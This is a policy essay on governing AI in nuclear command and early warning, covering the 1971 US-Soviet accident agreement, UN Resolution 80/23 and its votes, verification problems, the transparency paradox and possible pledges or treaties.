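Comparing two versions of the software can also avoid some of the unknowns. Suppose officers mistake 12 of every 1,000 planted false alarms for real attacks with the old version and 3 with the new. Nobody knows how likely a leader would be to launch after such a mistake, but if that chance is the same for both versions, the new one cuts the risk of a launch on a false alarm by three-quarters. About 2,000 planted alarms for each version would probably be enough to detect the difference.

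But if leaders trusted the new software so much that they were four times as likely to act on its alarms, the whole benefit would disappear. Two designs that both passed 2,000 drills could also differ greatly in how often they produced a rarer error. The better of two designs may still be too dangerous to use, but if one of them is the existing system, a government can at least reject any AI that does worse.

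## How do arms control discussions treat a state's own AI?

A nuclear-armed state can compare old and new warning software in secret, but a mistaken launch would also kill people in other countries, so those countries have good reason to care how it runs its own systems. Arms control has mostly dealt with the number and type of weapons that states aim at each other, though at least one agreement about internal risk sets a clear precedent.

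On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each side agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its own weapons. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or of unidentified objects on its warning systems, if either could create a risk of war. Each also had to give advance notice of any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

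In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard its own nuclear weapons. Eight months later, they agreed to a more familiar kind of limit, a freeze on their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each accepted the freeze because the other did, and each could check it by counting silos in satellite photographs. The 1971 promise set no number and allowed no inspections, but it also didn't depend on trust in the same way. Better locks on Soviet missiles would make a Soviet accident less likely even if the Americans did nothing, so the Soviet Union had no reason to regret keeping its promise.

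The agreement was easy to sign partly because it required little. Each side had to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary", so each judged its own compliance. All four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995 happened while the agreement was in force.

The agreement does not mention AI, but its wording would cover a launch that software caused by itself. The wording fits a launch ordered in response to a false alarm less well, because the President would give that order deliberately and with full authority. The duty to report unidentified objects would be more useful in that case. If American warning software falsely reported 200 missiles and bomber crews started their engines, a call to Moscow might reveal the error, or at least explain the bombers.

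### What the General Assembly asked for

In 2025 Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly, which had never before adopted a text on AI in nuclear command. On 1 December the Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes two ways AI could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort the information around a decision and leave less time to respond. The software could also malfunction, reflect biases, invent information or be exploited by an intruder. All of these except the intruder are internal risks. The resolution says only that they "could" happen, and gives no cases or estimates.

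The Assembly then "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This is strong language for a resolution that is not legally binding. The demand also covers more than the statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, it would apply to warning software that filters sensor readings. But the resolution doesn't define "control" or "oversight", so governments could dispute what it requires, as they could with the 2022 promise.

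The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. Operationalizing human control is the more demanding part, because most governments have affirmed it in some form but have said very little about how they put it into practice. States may leave out anything that would harm national security, and they decide for themselves whether to tell other governments about their measures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could also argue that the request isn't addressed to them, because "nuclear-weapon States" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

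Clearer doctrines would give outsiders information they now lack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compared AI in the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States, and found official positions so unclear that it called technical, media and industry reports crucial to the comparison (SIPRI, 2026). Rival governments also have secret intelligence, but they too must partly guess what an official phrase means in practice.

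The resolution calls for confidence-building measures but doesn't specify any. Such measures, which include notifications and published policies, let states see one another's conduct without limiting weapons. Mexico's delegate said the text had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

### Who opposed it, and why

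The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained.

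The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft earlier by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates that vote to 6 November, but UN records point to 31 October. On 30 October, Mexico said the committee would act on its draft the next morning. On 3 November, delegates were already explaining how they had voted (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The 6 November date may come from the end of the committee's voting period (UN General Assembly, *Report of the First Committee*, 2025).

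The committee also voted on a broader resolution about military AI, and comparing the two votes helps show what the nuclear-armed states objected to.

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| France | Against | For |
| United Kingdom | Against | For |
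| China | Abstained | For |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Pakistan | Abstained, if Mennesson and Harjani count it as a nuclear weapons state | For |

On 31 October, France delivered a joint statement in which it, the United States and Britain explained their votes on nuclear resolutions. When the American delegate spoke on 3 November, he referred the committee to that statement and gave no separate reason for opposing the text on AI.

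Britain and France probably objected to something specific in the nuclear resolution. They are unlikely to have objected to human control itself, since both had promised it in 2022 for every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision, and they supported the broader UN resolution on military AI. The nuclear resolution calls for human control over whole systems instead of "critical" actions, and asks states to publish how they maintain it. It also says that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on deterrence. The votes alone don't show which of these mattered most.

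The American objection seems to go further. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025. According to Klare, the US delegation said the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with this outlook. The objection is a weak criticism of Mexico's text, because that text called for further measures but created no body that could control anything.

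Russia had earlier complained that terms such as "meaningful human control" were undefined. That complaint would also apply to "human control and oversight", and it probably contributed to Russia's vote. But Russia also opposed the broader resolution and another on autonomous weapons, so it may have other concerns as well.

Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. India also abstained, arguing that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Its delegate said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. India used the same narrow form of this promise in October 2026. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

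All three make a fair point about the resolution's balance. The only benefits of AI it discusses concern disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. It omits the possibility that better software could distinguish a cloud from a missile. But its demand would still allow a state to use such software under an officer's control, so the omission is a better reason to rewrite the preamble than to withhold support.

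Switzerland also abstained on the paragraph about technical faults. It thought that malfunction and intrusion were general digital risks, not ones specific to AI, and that the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first criticism is fair, since a faulty chip caused the 1980 alarms without any AI. The second seems too strict, because the paragraph says that faults could produce misleading outputs with potentially catastrophic results, which includes cases where a person believes the output.

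Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over nuclear-armed states, which had still "elected to turn their back". It also objected to the word "possible" in the title, because it considers the risks real. Mexico's concessions had disappointed some of its supporters without winning the vote of any nuclear power.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the 2026 session, but it is unclear whether that session adopted a new text on it. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that in October the First Committee again approved Japan's general resolution on nuclear disarmament, by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions, but this vote is not evidence of any decision about AI.

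### Reviews, summits and dialogues

States that belong to the NPT meet every few years to review it. The 2026 review conference ended in May without agreement, the third failure in a row. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states insisted on removing every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". The United States said it had proposed talks among all five on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but Kimball considers the offer vague.

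The conference still produced some information about AI, because the American, Russian and French governments submitted national reports that covered human control. A review conference can therefore get states to publish something even when they agree on nothing. The reports would be more useful if other governments could ask questions about them, such as whether "in the loop" means that an officer sees the original sensor data.

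Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul summit produced the blueprint that repeats the broad promise of human control. Kimball thinks the meetings have done important work, but lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear command. One meeting might cover drone targeting, civilian AI safety and nuclear warning.

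The broader 2025 UN resolution also provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive. He adds that diplomacy around the voluntary American declaration on military AI, which began in 2023, has stalled under the second Trump administration.

The United States and China have started a separate dialogue. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Express Tribune reported that China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name refers to nuclear weapons. But a channel for incidents could serve some of the same purposes as the 1971 notifications if both governments agreed to use it for faults in their warning systems. Unlike some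 other forums, it would also involve two governments that have such systems.

On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by calling for human control of all weapons. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story, says that the treaty's 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The declaration is good evidence that many countries are worried, but it does not bind any government whose use of AI could cause a nuclear accident.

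Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, raised one of these worries at a forum before the conference, saying that governments would have to interpret other nations' intentions while also keeping track of how complex AI systems behave (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). For example, if a rival's forces suddenly went on alert, a government might not know whether the rival's leader had ordered it or had been misled by software.

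### Why software is hard to verify

Kimball proposes that the five NPT nuclear-weapon states freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. By his count, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. He argues that each country could verify the freeze with its own intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo during the months it takes to dig.

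States could not use photographs to verify a limit on AI, because the computers in a warning centre look the same whether they run fixed rules or a neural network. The owner can copy a program in minutes, hide the copy on another machine and change it shortly before a crisis. Much of the same hardware and software also has legitimate uses in conventional forces, so finding it on a military base would be weak evidence of a violation.

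Even if a state let inspectors in, they could miss a violation. Suppose a treaty banned machine learning from the 250 or so systems in American nuclear command, and inspectors could examine 25 of them at random. If one system used machine learning, they would have a 10% chance of choosing it. If five did, they would have a 41% chance of choosing at least one. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise machine learning and that nobody removes it first. With a day's notice, technicians could reinstall the old software, then restore the new version after the inspectors left.

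Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. A matching fingerprint at the next visit would show that the same file was on the machine, but not what had run there in between or whether officers relied on a different machine.

Even a successful inspection would leave the main safety question open. An inspector could confirm that a state was using a particular model and still not know how it would classify an unfamiliar signal in a crisis, since the state doesn't know that either. With a numerical limit on missiles, by contrast, a rival can learn most of what it wants to know by counting them.

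Some measures that limit the damage from AI without regulating it are much easier to verify. For instance, a rival can look for signs that warheads are stored away from their missiles. If they are, the quality of the warning software is less urgent.

### The transparency paradox

A state that wants to convince its rivals that its AI is safe has to disclose something about it, but they may also learn from the disclosure how to defeat the system. Kimball refers readers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's December 2025 article on this problem, *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control*.

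Suppose country A announces that its warning software ignores objects below a certain speed, because these have always turned out to be aircraft or debris. Country B may be relieved that its aircraft will not set off an alarm. But B also learns how slowly a missile must fly to escape detection. If A says nothing, B might assume the worst and put its own forces on higher alert.

The conflict is sharper for some kinds of information than for others.

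| What a state could disclose | How it might reassure a rival | How an attacker might use it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer must approve every launch order | Software alone cannot start a war | Hardly at all |
| Warning computers have no link to launch equipment | A warning error cannot fire a missile | To rule out one route for a cyberattack |
| One warning channel uses no machine learning | One flaw in a model cannot trigger both channels | To choose which channel to deceive |
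| Officers missed 3 of 1,000 planted false alarms | The human check works well in drills | To estimate whether a deception would succeed |
| Detection thresholds and training data | Outside experts could look for errors | To disguise a missile or imitate one |

A state can disclose its rules for people and connections while keeping its technical settings secret. Disclosing the rules gives away little and addresses the fear of an automatic launch, whereas disclosing the settings could do serious damage. National security is therefore a poor reason for refusing to say whether an officer must approve a launch.

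The disclosures that are safest for a state to make are also the easiest to fake. A state that has secretly automated its retaliation could publish the same doctrine as one that keeps an officer in the launch chain. Detailed test data would be harder to invent convincingly, especially if experts could ask about it, but states most want to protect that information. Publishing a doctrine therefore works much better for clearing up honest misunderstandings than for exposing a lie.

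Honest misunderstandings may well be a larger problem than deception for internal risk. A state gains little beyond avoiding criticism from exaggerating its safeguards against its own accidents. It has a stronger reason to lie about a system that would help it win a war or guarantee retaliation. A rival should therefore trust a state's claim that it strictly tests its warning software more than a claim that it has no automated retaliation system.

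### What states could do without inspections

Two governments that cannot reach a treaty can instead make parallel unilateral pledges. Each announces its own measure and hopes the other will match it, without negotiating a text. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of many short-range American nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps about a week later. They acted far faster than negotiators could have, but the pledges included no system for verification.

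In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither government could check the other's targeting computers, and both could restore the old targets within minutes. The change offered some protection against an accidental launch, but none against a leader who believed a false alarm and ordered the missiles retargeted. Pledges on AI could have the same weakness if they covered only what the software does outside a crisis.

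A useful pledge would therefore describe behaviour in a crisis as well. The United States might declare that it will always keep one warning channel free of machine learning, and that its officers will not switch to a merged display when tension rises. Russia could declare the same about its own channels. Neither could confirm the other's claim, but each would reduce its own risk of a false alarm by keeping its word, which is also the logic of the 1971 agreement.

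Exchanges on testing could go further without revealing any state's systems. Engineers from both sides could compare methods for measuring whether two sensors share errors, or for planting false alarms in drills without the officers noticing. They could practise on invented data and a publicly available model. Each side would improve its own tests and keep the results secret. The main danger is that engineers' questions would reveal their own systems' weaknesses, so governments would have to agree in advance which topics to avoid.

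States could also update the old duty to notify, so that if faulty software caused bombers to start their engines, their owner would tell its rival what had happened before the rival drew its own conclusions. In a crisis, the rival might not believe the call, since a government preparing an attack would have reason to make the same one. The call would be more credible if the two militaries had used the channel for minor faults in calmer times, and if the rival could see the bombers returning to normal. The notice would also have to reach the people who needed it, unlike Norway's announcement of its rocket launch in 1995.

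Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear command, and on their safeguards, to a standing group of government experts. The group could, for instance, ask Britain and France which actions they consider "critical" and compare the answers. Diplomats might only repeat their published doctrine, but repeated questions would still make it harder for a government to change its policy unnoticed. The group could also discuss further limits. The proposal goes beyond resolution 80/23, which asks states to inform other governments voluntarily and creates no group to receive the information.

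### National measures or binding rules?

The nuclear-armed states have mostly preferred to set their own rules. They know their own systems, can act without waiting for a rival, and can change a rule when the software changes. A treaty could take years to negotiate and might regulate a kind of AI that nobody uses any more. India's complaint that states don't share an understanding of the basic concepts also has some merit, because a binding rule about "control" would be of little use if every signatory understood the word differently.

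Kimball argues that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate" and calls for national legislation and new international agreements. The American reversal on military AI between 2024 and 2025, which took only one change of administration, supports him. A country can also leave a treaty, but it usually has to give notice, which gives other governments time to respond. Countries without nuclear weapons can also argue that they would suffer from a nuclear war that another country's software helped to start, yet have no part in deciding how much risk to accept.

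National measures should work fairly well where an AI system would make the state that owns it less safe, because that state loses nothing by rejecting the system, even if its rivals cheat. When AI protects its owner but leaves other countries worse off, the owner will restrain itself too little. A binding rule is most needed in that case, but that is also when a state gains most by cheating, and nobody has a reliable way to catch it.

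A general ban on AI in nuclear command is unattractive because it would forbid some useful software, such as programs that predict equipment failures, and because the most dangerous systems would be among the easiest to hide. A ban only on launching nuclear weapons without a human decision is more likely to succeed. Most nuclear-armed states have already promised something close to it, so it would require little change from them, and it would turn promises that a government can quickly abandon into a legal duty. However, compliance could not be verified with any confidence, and the ban would not address AI's effect on the information that reaches a leader.

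A modern version of the 1971 agreement seems more realistic for that information. Each state would accept a legal duty to test AI before using it in warning or planning, to keep an independent source of warning data, and to notify others of dangerous faults. It would choose its own technical methods and keep the results secret. Critics could fairly say the duty would be nearly impossible to enforce. But it would give government officials something to cite when a commander wanted to skip the tests, and a state could meet it without trusting its rival.

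The nuclear-armed states have shown little sign of wanting even this much. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments continue to limit. No nuclear-armed state is known to have voted for the resolution. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026, and it has no successor to which negotiators could add a duty about AI.
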